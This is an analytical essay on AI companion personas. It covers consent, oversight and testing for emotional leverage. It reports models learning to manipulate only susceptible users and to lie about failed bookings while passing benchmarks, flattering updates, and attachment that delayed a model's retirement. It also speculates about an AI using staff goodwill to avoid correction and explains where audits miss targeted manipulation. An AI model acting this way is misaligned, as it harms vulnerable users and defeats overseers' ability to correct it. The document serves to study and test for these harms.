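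Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves people able to make their own choices and is often benign or even valuable. Her best-known example is romantic love, which may require a good deal of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people rely on it to calm one another's insecurities and get through awkward moments. An AI companion that flatters a shy user before a job interview is doing what a kind friend might do.

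Calling a choice manipulated can also condescend to the person who made it. Sarah Skwire raised this objection against the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who had condemned some sales practices as manipulative. She suspected that they inferred manipulation from choices they considered irrational. Critics with plenty of friends could make the same mistake about people who talk to software every night. Protection can also hurt the people it is meant for. When Doubao and Qwen withdrew their user-made characters, some adults lost a companion they had chosen, understood to be artificial and relied on.

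These arguments are strong enough to rule out a general ban on companions for adults. People don't need perfect foresight to make a choice that others should respect, and the month-long trial found no measurable harm to emotional health from a warmer manner. But the same comparisons count against letting providers influence users however they like. Patients consent to therapists who stir up strong feelings, but a therapist who used those feelings to sell a patient a holiday apartment would be abusing that consent. A novelist can't rewrite the last chapter when a particular reader is about to stop reading, whereas a provider could adjust a companion to keep a user from leaving.

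Restricting providers is also somewhat paternalistic. Some users would gladly accept advertising from a companion in return for a lower price, and a complete ban on sales would take away that option. Requiring the company to ask separately for consent to advertising would let them keep it.

### Does the relationship serve the user's own aims?

Alignment usually means making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users want, or what it ought to do. Many technical methods treat what people want as fixed and independent of the system. Kirk and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when someone has a continuing relationship with an AI, because each keeps changing the other's behavior. They propose "socioaffective alignment", aligning a system with a person's goals while accounting for how the relationship shapes those goals.

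They call the corresponding failure social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI scores well in a way its makers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean. In the social version, an AI uses flattery or closeness to get longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen even if neither the company nor the user intends it.

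Kirk and colleagues organize the subject around three needs that psychologists consider basic: competence, autonomy and relatedness (the sense of belonging with others). Each leads to a dilemma for the designer of a persona:

- A companion can give people what they want now or challenge them for the sake of what they want later. If it writes every difficult message for a user, the user may never learn to write one.
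- People may welcome an assistant's help with decisions, but the more it shapes their preferences, the harder it becomes to tell which choices are their own.
- A companion can relieve loneliness, but it can also make human company seem like too much trouble, since friends disagree and get tired.

Suppose a woman moves to a new city and starts using an AI companion, fully informed, to get through the months before she makes friends. Two years later, she talks to it every night and has stopped trying to make friends. Her consent was valid and nobody deceived her, but the relationship no longer does what she wanted it for. She may have changed her mind about friends, which is her right. A provider concerned with socioaffective alignment would give her a chance to notice the change and decide whether she wants it.

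The approach is more a research agenda than a finished test. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a legitimate change in someone's preferences from undue influence. Someone must also determine what a user's long-term interests are. If the provider does, the paternalism objection applies again, and more strongly, because the provider has money at stake. Kirk and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard. A system could try to change a user's behavior only if the user wants this help, and could rely on evidence and sound argument to do it. The woman in the new city could state her aim at the start, and the system could later remind her of it in her own words.

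### Possible repairs

Four changes could make consent to a persona more meaningful. The trials of memory and warmth tested none of them, so the case for each rests on reasoning.

With **separate consent for each use**, the provider would ask individually about remembering personal matters, imitating a real person's voice, recommending products for payment and passing the persona to a new owner. This addresses uses the person never agreed to, but it does little about the user's attachment to the persona, and too many questions would lead people to click through them all. A few questions would be enough if they covered the uses that would surprise a reasonable user and each defaulted to "no".

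A provider could renew consent by asking users every few months whether they want to continue. This only partly solves the problem of users consenting before they become attached, because they are already attached when they are asked again. If the persona asks in its usual voice, the question becomes another plea to stay. A plain screen could ask instead, and show how many hours the user has spent with the persona, what they have bought on its advice and what they originally wanted from it. Users should also be able to pause without losing the persona, so that they can answer after some time away.

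**Limits set in advance.** At sign-up, a user could rule out purchases, conversations after midnight or any attempt to delay a goodbye. Of the four repairs, this one best addresses attachment, because people decide before they have anything to lose. It also helps where disclosure doesn't, because a purchase stays blocked even if the persona's voice moves the user. But people change their minds for good reasons, and their earlier choices shouldn't bind them forever. A delay of a day or two before a limit loosens would respect both the earlier choice and the later one. The persona must have no part in persuading the user to loosen it.

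A button could let the user switch to a plain assistant, which would give the same information without the voice, the name or the affection. This plain mode would be more useful for single decisions than as a replacement for a companion, whose manner is much of what its user values. The widower could ask the plain assistant about the subscription and see whether the annual plan still appealed to him. That would help him tell how much of the appeal came from the voice, which a notice about artificial speech can't do. He would have to think of pressing the button, however, so a provider might switch modes automatically before any payment.

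### Children

Young children can't consent to a tailored persona the way adults can. They may understand that a character is a computer and still be unable to judge why it praises them or what a company gains from their affection. A parent can give permission on their behalf, but the child still can't make these judgments. Giving permission makes the parent responsible for deciding whether the persona is good for the child, which requires a realistic view of how it behaves after weeks of use.

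Klenk's remark about parents helps explain why a company can't claim a parent's freedom to influence children. A father may get his daughter to brush her teeth by turning it into a game, without explaining tooth decay. His duty to look after her and his years of knowing her excuse this. A company that made its character sulk until she opened the app would be using a similar technique without that duty. Even a kind persona can harm a child. Kirk and colleagues cite research that associates overpraise with a risk of narcissism in children, and a persona trained to please could praise a child all day.

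The paternalism objection is weak for an eight-year-old, because making decisions for children is part of raising them, but it gets stronger through the teenage years. A 16-year-old may have good reasons to discuss something with an AI that she can't tell her parents, and a rule that gave parents every transcript could take away the help along with the risk. The case for letting teenagers use a plain or mildly friendly assistant in private is stronger than the case for letting them agree to a romantic persona designed to deepen a bond.

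### People in acute grief

Grief doesn't usually remove an adult's ability to make decisions, and people arrange funerals and sell houses within weeks of a death. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that emotional desperation may make people especially vulnerable to pressure. People also usually consent to a persona calmly and grow fond of it later, but when it simulates someone they have lost, the attachment exists before the first conversation. Limits set at sign-up therefore come too late to reflect a detached judgment.

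Acute grief usually eases within months or a few years, much sooner than childhood ends, so it is reasonable to postpone the commitments that are hardest to undo. A provider could offer a short trial without advertising, purchases or a long contract, then ask for consent again after several months. It could also store recordings of the dead person safely, so that nobody has to decide in the first week for fear of losing them. Someone other than the simulation should ask for consent, because refusing a simulated husband who asks to stay could feel like losing him again.

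A compulsory waiting period would be harder to justify. Mourners may most want to hear the dead person's voice in the first weeks, when people already replay voicemails without anyone's approval. Few participants in the Boulder study were newly bereaved, so it can't show whether a griefbot would comfort or harm people at that stage.

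## How can a tailored persona weaken oversight?

Even a user who has validly consented to a persona may need other people to notice when it misleads her and to stop it. Oversight is the ability of users, staff, auditors and regulators to see what a system does and correct it. Tailoring can weaken oversight by hiding bad behavior in private conversations with a few users. Training on users' approval can teach a model to mistreat only the people who reward it for doing so. Correcting a persona may also require the support of people who are too fond of it to want it changed.

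### What an audit can miss

Auditors often test a system by opening a new account. This works for behavior that every user gets, such as the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. But a companion that has talked with someone every night for a year draws on notes that a new account doesn't have. If its bad behavior depends on those notes, auditors may miss it no matter how many new accounts they test.

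Auditors could read real users' histories instead, but they would need a lot of them. Suppose a system manipulates a share p of its users, and an auditor reads the histories of n users chosen at random. The chance of missing every manipulated user is

(1 − p)^n

If the system manipulates 2% of users, an auditor who reads 50 histories has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of missing them all. With 150 histories, the chance falls to about 5%. If the system manipulates only one user in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 histories to get the same 5%.

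These figures hold only if the auditor recognizes every case of manipulation they read. An auditor who recognizes only half of the cases would find nothing in 150 histories about 22% of the time. Even one who recognizes every case would find only about three in 150, which a company could dismiss as isolated errors. Averages also hide the problem. If manipulation raised a harm score by 50 points for 2% of users, the average for all users would rise by one point.

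An auditor can save effort by correctly guessing who is at risk. If 2% of users were manipulated and all of them were among the heaviest-using 10%, then 20% of that group would be affected, and an auditor who read 14 randomly chosen histories from it would have less than a 5% chance of finding no manipulated users. But a search of heavy users could miss a newly bereaved person who had used a griefbot for only a week.

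### Privacy and inspection

These histories may contain the most private things a person has ever written, and protecting them can make faults harder to find. In 2025, Anthropic investigated bugs that had made its Claude models' answers worse. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), its tests had missed the problems users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The users who reported problems knew that something was wrong, but a manipulated user may not realize it and so may not complain.

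An auditor could ask users for permission to read their chat histories, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Someone in a secret romance with an AI companion might be especially likely to refuse.

Software could also search the conversations first, as OpenAI's classifiers did in the study of emotional use of ChatGPT, so that people read only the suspicious ones. This reduces the intrusion but doesn't end it. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of manipulative histories and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 users, 200 of them manipulated, it would flag 180 real cases and 490 false ones. Staff would read the private conversations of 490 people who had not been manipulated, and would still miss 20 people who had.

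Another approach is to limit what can vary between users. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) considers the objection that personalization would split AI into billions of systems that nobody could audit. She proposes "bounded personalization", in which style and emphasis can vary but accuracy and safety rules stay the same for everyone, so auditors would have one standard to check against. But she lists tone among the things clearly appropriate to personalize, and in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer manner made people more attached. She does ask for safeguards in emotionally charged situations and for vulnerable people, though a companion app may be dealing with both most of the time.

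### How training can single out susceptible users

A model can learn to treat a few users badly without anyone intending it. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of candid advice, while two approve only when the model encourages a bad habit. A model that is candid with everyone pleases 98 users, and one that encourages everyone pleases two. A model that can tell the two groups apart and respond to each accordingly pleases all 100, so training that maximizes approval rewards this behavior.

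Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to produce more replies like those that had earned a thumbs-up, then repeated the process with new conversations.

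When every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one task, it told users that it had booked their travel when the booking had failed. The researchers then made a therapy-like task more realistic by having most users reward good advice and a minority reward encouragement of things like drug use. Each conversation began with background suggesting that the user was either independent or prone to depend on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and behaved properly with everyone else. The effect also appeared when the background didn't describe these users as gullible.

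Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the change. The model scored the same after training with 2% susceptible users as it had before. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model then stopped lying but began talking users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

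The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The researchers wrote the rules for what the simulated users would reward, and real people are less consistent. But they got similar harmful behavior from several Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A deployed persona with a long memory would have plenty of information to tell its users apart.

Evidence from real products supports parts of this account. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably contributed to this behavior. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its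 other tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. However, the update changed the model's manner in general, and OpenAI did not report that the model had singled anyone out.

Users may also approve of conversations that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might disempower people in ways they would regret. Conversations with these signs were rare, but users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. The paper notes that some people may want to defer to an AI.

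How strongly ratings favor agreement seems to depend on who gives them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked three sets of human ratings that developers can use for training. Raters usually preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly, and often in cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable reply had a 23-point advantage on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own questions. In the same kind of case, it had a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values from annotators in five countries. The Chatbot Arena votes are closer to the feedback a companion app would collect, because they come from people judging answers to their own questions.

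None of these studies found a deployed model that mistreats only its susceptible users. The simulation shows why ordinary benchmarks could miss such behavior, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

### Memory and sycophancy

Information about a user can change how a model responds to that person, whatever the model learned in training. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this chat history, and used an AI to rate how readily the replies affirmed the user instead of pointing out a fault.

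A memory profile, which condenses the conversation history into key details, made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini 16%. It made no significant difference to GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when given the conversations themselves, but not when given the profile. It also became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that involved no real user, so the effect can't all come from information about the user.

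Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested 14 models on about 3,300 messages from invented users, placing different material before each message. They counted agreement only when the user needed correcting.

| Material before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of that user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long personal conversation | +3.53 |
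| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation without a profile | −1.45 |

A profile of someone else made little difference. The matching profile made all 14 models more agreeable, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Tests on a blank account would therefore be fairly accurate for Claude 4.6 Opus but very misleading for GPT-4o Mini. These results, like the one for GPT 5.1, suggest that developers can give a model memory without making it much more sycophantic.

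The profiles in the Meta study were clear and always relevant, whereas real memories can be sparse or wrong, so the size of the increase may not carry over to ordinary use. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from the most open writers. The users who least wanted correction therefore received the least, although this is far from targeting vulnerable people.

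### How GPT-4o came back

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI trained updates to the model on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users.

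On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users had no transition period and that old conversations opened in GPT-5.

Users protested within hours of GPT-4o's removal, many under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who describes GPT-5 as "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Another user, who had relied on GPT-4o as a creative partner, called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

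OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in the next day and promised to bring the model back for subscribers. By August 12, all paying users could choose it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen a particular one. People who had won GPT-4o back could therefore lose it in the conversations where they cared about it most. In October, Altman said publicly that GPT-4o was harming some users, but that paying adults could keep it for the time being.

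On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now offered similar warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. To Vima points out that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure is also a poor measure of how many others would have liked to use the model, since only paying users could select it, and they had to reselect it for each new chat.

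More than 20,000 people signed petitions, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It kept an older version available to outside developers and withdrew the later version on February 17. Some users tried to build their own replacements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

### Customer feedback or an obstacle to safety?

The protests can be read as ordinary customer feedback. People were paying for a product that OpenAI changed overnight, and some had built their work around it. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake for that reason. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that companies should give users at least several months' warning before withdrawing a model, unless the model risks catastrophic harm. OpenAI also used the complaints to improve the personality of later models.

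On the other reading, users' attachment kept a harmful model running. Before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI had admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. After OpenAI brought it back, it stayed available for another six months. To Vima reports that a California judge combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harms among ChatGPT users. It also reports that OpenAI officials wanted to retire GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm hard to contain. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement.

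The users' posts partly support each reading. Wu analyzed 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6,270 accounts over eight months. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. In Lai's smaller sample from the first week or so, about twice as many posts were about a relationship as about depending on the model for work.

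Asking for more notice doesn't conflict with safety, but asking OpenAI to remove a safeguard might. About a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed changes to the model's behavior, including safety measures and automatic switching. Only 12% of those posts cited the relationship, while 39% complained that there was no adequate substitute. But people who publicly defend a model may prefer to talk about its quality, and their sense that nothing can replace it could come from attachment.

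These counts come from a self-selected group, since people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu also had GPT-4o mini sort the posts and has only partly checked its accuracy.

OpenAI's conduct makes it harder to blame the delay on attachment alone. The model helped the company grow, and only paying customers got it back, so OpenAI had a financial reason to give in. Its retirement announcement mentioned warmth and usage but left out the safety concerns that officials had discussed internally, so users had less to go on in weighing those concerns. Some users also had strong personal evidence that the model helped. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. But the same model can harm other users, and no user can judge its overall effect from their own experience.

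The case shows that users' attachment can make a model harder to withdraw and can help delay its withdrawal. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o, even though posting peaked around the final retirement. The model didn't need to organize the campaign, and users' affection had the same effect whether or not anyone had designed the model to inspire it.

### Attachment among staff

Employees who supervise an AI can become fond of it too, especially if they work with it every day and it remembers them. They might then interpret a worrying result generously, put off reporting it or hesitate to retrain the model. An AI that had learned what its supervisors liked could in principle use their goodwill to avoid correction. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training usually has no information about the individuals who rate it, which limits it to tactics that work on the average rater. That protection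 weakens when raters talk with the model themselves and reveal something of their personalities.

There is little evidence that tailored personas weaken oversight. In August 2025, about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 models that Anthropic had shut down, but the reports don't show that any of them supervised the models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* lists the company's reasons as user demand, safety considerations and uncertainty about the moral status of AI. Anthropic's announcement, quoted by MindStudio, describes Opus 3 as a model that many researchers "both in and outside Anthropic find particularly compelling". Researchers can admire a model without becoming less willing to correct it, and keeping an old model available can help research.

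Anthropic has also acted on a model's stated wishes. Before retiring Claude Sonnet 3.6, it asked the model for its preferences, which included a standard process for such interviews and more support for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then introduced both. This shows that a model's statements about its own retirement can influence company policy, though it isn't evidence of manipulation, because the requests were harmless and the company acted on them openly.

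Not all employees of AI companies are fond of their company's models. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee known online as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon. None of these cases shows an AI using a personal bond to influence the people who oversee it.

### What users notice before auditors do

People who have used a persona for months may notice a harmful change before any auditor does. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flattering, users on X and Reddit were soon baiting it into absurd praise. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong and began a full rollback on Monday. A year later, users reported for a month that Claude's responses had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three separate changes.

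User reports can also ease the conflict between oversight and privacy, because a user who reports a conversation can choose to share it. An attached user may be a more useful reporter than an indifferent one, since she knows the persona's usual manner well enough to recognize when it starts pressuring her.

But users who notice a change may not know whether it is harmful. The users who tried the flattering update before its release liked it, while many #keep4o users objected to switching that OpenAI had introduced as a safeguard. A company that treated every complaint as a fault report might remove its own safeguards. Users are also better at noticing sudden changes than gradual ones. If a companion becomes slightly more possessive each month, its user may get used to it, and she has no identical companion to compare it with.

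## How can developers test for targeted emotional leverage?

Users can report a harmful persona only after they have used it, so developers also need tests to run before release. Existing tests measure how readily a model invites attachment, or how far a conversation changes people's beliefs. They don't compare how someone responds to the same request from a tailored persona and a neutral one. Developers could make that comparison with existing tools, but they would need hundreds of volunteers, and a model that detected the test might behave better than usual.

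### What models write to attached users

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) turned Reddit users' accounts of AI companionship into a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts for comparing models. They identified user behaviors in 53 detailed posts, such as naming the AI, declaring love for it and preferring it to people. Language models then wrote 368 messages showing 31 of these behaviors. Another model, Qwen-3, graded the tested models' replies for traits that encourage companionship, such as claiming feelings or prolonging the conversation, and for traits that set boundaries, such as mentioning that the AI is software or suggesting a friend or therapist.

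Kaffee and colleagues tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and all four encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 encouraged it the most and Phi-4 the least. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users professed love or friendship, but it set few boundaries with users who disclosed loneliness, grief or mental health problems. The researchers conclude that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable. This conclusion fits Claude better than o3-mini, which set more boundaries with these users.

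Each model answered each message once, with no earlier conversation, so INTIMA shows how a model responds to a stranger who sounds attached. Some of its labels are also debatable. Follow-up questions can count as a way of retaining the user, though good listeners ask them too.

In a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Persona-Aware Boundary-Setting and Companionship-Reinforcing Behaviour in LLM Companions*, van der Velden (2026) began 124 INTIMA prompts with a one-sentence user profile. The seven profiles included "I am 14 years old" and "I feel distressed when I am disconnected". Both models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, directed the 14-year-old to other people more often than the older users, but age had no other significant effect. Replies to the distressed user and to a user who felt fine offline differed significantly on five of eight measures for Gemini and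 on one for GPT-5.4-mini.

The abstract concludes that both models prioritize keeping users engaged over protecting them. The thesis's results don't support this for GPT-5.4-mini, and even the direction of Gemini's shift is unclear. The results tables put the same label, "Fine", beside humanlike language for both models, but according to the text, Gemini used more humanlike language with the distressed user and GPT-5.4-mini used less. The thesis also reports 24 statistical tests per model without correcting for their number. After a standard correction, only three of Gemini's seven significant results would remain, and one of GPT-5.4-mini's two. Nobody checked the grader, GPT-4o-mini, against human judgment. Sending the same message from different users is still a good idea, and the thesis is a reason to try it with a stronger method.

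*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger method. A language model played 42 invented users, who disclosed things at four depths, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. The tested models then received the same messages after different histories. Across four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the history significantly changed the replies in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%), after correction for the number of tests.

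The conversation history most often affected whether a model accepted the user's view of a situation. One user mentioned concentrating on work and climbing. The model Qwen3-32B praised this as a smart way to manage energy when the conversation had gradually become personal, but called it a "shield" against the user's real feelings when the conversation had been emotional throughout.

These effects could outlast the emotional part of the conversation. Of 38 differences present at the end of a vulnerable episode, 30 were still detectable after four ordinary exchanges, at a median of 58% of their original size. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol brought up a user's earlier panic attacks when the user only needed to find the instructions for a project. The study did not include real users, who might find this considerate or intrusive.

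Kwok and colleagues found differences in 20.4% of comparisons when they changed both the depth of the disclosures and the time spent on them, but in at most about 2% when they changed only the deepest disclosure or only the order. A tester who adds one dramatic disclosure to an otherwise bland history may therefore miss an effect that builds up over many disclosures.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced a test for emotional reliance, in which a language model checks whether replies break the company's policy on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among six categories of tests for users under 18 and reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also lists mental health tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies.

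Because OpenAI builds the under-18 tests from difficult real cases, the scores don't estimate how often dependence-forming replies occur in ordinary use. A reply passes if it complies with the policy, so the tests don't measure whether a user who has grown fond of ChatGPT finds its suggestions harder to refuse.

### What people do after talking with a model

Google DeepMind measured influence on people directly in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one option. The researchers told one version of the model to use tactics such as guilt and fear, and another to pursue the same kind of goal without deceiving anyone. A comparison group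 read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

When the researchers asked Gemini to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained one, compared with 8.8% when they didn't ask. But the two versions were about equally good at changing people's opinions and getting them to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. The results differed by subject. In the supplement conversations, for example, asking for manipulative tactics made Gemini better at reversing people's preferences. Results from India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company shouldn't assume that a test in one country holds in another.

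Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, also found that manipulative language is a poor guide to how much a conversation changes users' beliefs. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness or investing. Some versions of the model had a hidden goal, either benign or harmful, such as making the user more dependent on AI. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100.

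The researchers then scored the conversations with prompts from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of the nine scores these produced, only a general persuasiveness rating correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly (0.137). Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the participant's personality and demographic details clearly improved predictions for only one of the four models.

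Even the best predictor, GPT-4o, was wrong by an average of 14.3 points. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, so always guessing "no change" would have been almost as accurate. Developers therefore can't yet replace volunteers with a model that predicts how they will react.

### A paired test

The studies by Akbulut and Shen measure influence by an assistant that people have just met. To isolate leverage from an attachment, a developer could run a paired test:

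1. Write pairs of users who have the same age, budget and needs but differ in one disclosed attachment. One widower might have told the system about Sunday film nights with his late wife, and the other about Sunday film nights at a local club. The two histories should be equally long and detailed.
2. Load each history into the product's memory in the usual way, and check that the system can recall it. If it can't, finding no effect would mean little.
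3. Make the same request through a neutral persona and a tailored one, such as asking the user to renew a subscription for a year. Both personas should have the same facts and make the same offer, so that only the character differs.
4. Have the simulated user refuse once, in the same words each time, because pressure may start only after a refusal.
5. Record what the system writes. Graders who don't know which persona wrote a reply should mark any appeal to the attachment that has no bearing on the decision.
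6. Repeat the test with consenting people who have a comparable attachment. Assign them to a persona at random and record what they do.

Testers can have each simulated user talk to both personas by resetting the user's memory in between. Each human participant should talk to only one, because someone who has already refused a request may refuse it again just to be consistent.

As an illustration, the result could be a single number, the leverage gap:

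leverage gap = share who yield to the tailored persona − share who yield to the neutral persona

If 30% of people renew when the tailored persona asks and 20% when the neutral one does, the gap is 10 percentage points. This isn't an established measure, and the gap alone doesn't prove leverage, because a tailored persona may be clearer or more pleasant. If the gap is also 10 points among the users without the attachment, the persona is more persuasive in general, but if their gap is zero, the attachment is probably responsible.

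People may also follow a persona's recommendation because the advice is good. A tester can rule this out by offering two subscriptions that differ only in price and having the persona recommend the more expensive one. Users gain nothing by agreeing, so if they agree more often with a tailored persona than with a generic one, it is hard to attribute the difference to better service.

### How many people the test needs

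Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a rise in yielding from 20% to 30%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 293

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power, while 0.25 is the average of the two rates. The 0.1 is the leverage gap. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps need far more people:

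| Yield to the neutral persona | Yield to the tailored persona | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 81 |
| 20% | 30% | about 293 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,094 |
| 20% | 21.2% | about 17,800 |

Comparing attached with unattached people also takes a larger study. If the gap is 10 points for one type of person and zero for the other, detecting that difference requires about 540 people in each of four groups.

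The last row of the table is for a case where only 2% of users are susceptible. If a tailored persona raises yielding from 20% to 80% among those users and has no effect on anyone else, the average rises by only 1.2 percentage points. A study with 293 people per group would include about six susceptible people in each and would almost certainly find no significant effect. A study that recruited only susceptible people could detect the same effect with a few dozen participants.

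Developers should report results for groups likely to be at high risk, as well as the average for all users. These groups might include recently bereaved people, the heaviest users and people who say the persona is their closest friend. Each group has to be large enough to study separately, which usually means recruiting extra people from it. Researchers should choose the groups before seeing the data, to avoid singling out groups that differ only by chance.

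### Voices, faces and long relationships

A grader who reads transcripts can't detect leverage that comes from a voice. To test for it, researchers could have participants hear the same script in a plain synthetic voice, a pleasant unfamiliar voice or a clone of the voice of someone they know. Comparing the first two shows how much leverage a likable voice adds, and comparing the last two shows how much familiarity adds. Each condition needs several speakers, and everyone whose voice is cloned has to consent.

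Developers should test the effect of faces by giving some groups sound alone and others sound with a matching face, since a mismatched face may have weakened the effect in the study by Kuch and colleagues.

A live voice system can also change its tone when a user refuses. Researchers could play its replies to listeners who don't know what the user answered and ask them how hurt the speaker sounds. If the voice sounds more hurt after refusals, the system is putting pressure on users that a transcript would not show.

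Long relationships are harder to reproduce. Loading a year of invented conversations into a model's memory can show how it treats an attached user, but it can't make a volunteer attached. Volunteers would have to use the same persona for weeks. Researchers could then choose at random whether that persona or a plain assistant makes the request, giving both the same information. Making the request to some participants after one week, others after four and the rest after twelve would show whether the gap between the persona and the assistant grows. Each person should get the request only once, so that an earlier answer doesn't affect a later one.

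Developers could also keep simulated accounts running for months and retest them after each update. Given Kwok's results, these accounts should contain many small confidences as well as the occasional crisis.

### Refusals, goodbyes and purchases

An attachment may affect a decision to leave more than a decision to buy, so the test should cover several kinds of request:

| Situation | What to record about the system | What to record about the person | Useful comparison |
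|---|---|---|---|
| The user refuses | How often it asks again, and whether it mentions hurt or their shared past | Whether they change their answer | A neutral persona that asks again equally often |
| The user says goodbye | Whether it accepts the goodbye | Extra messages and minutes, and any repeated goodbyes | A friendly reply that leaves the conversation open |
| The user considers buying | What it recommends, and whether it discloses any payment | Money spent, and whether they want a refund a week later | The same offer from a plain assistant |

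The test should include a friendly reply for comparison, which the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues lacked. It should also use accounts with months of conversation, because their audit of companion apps had none.

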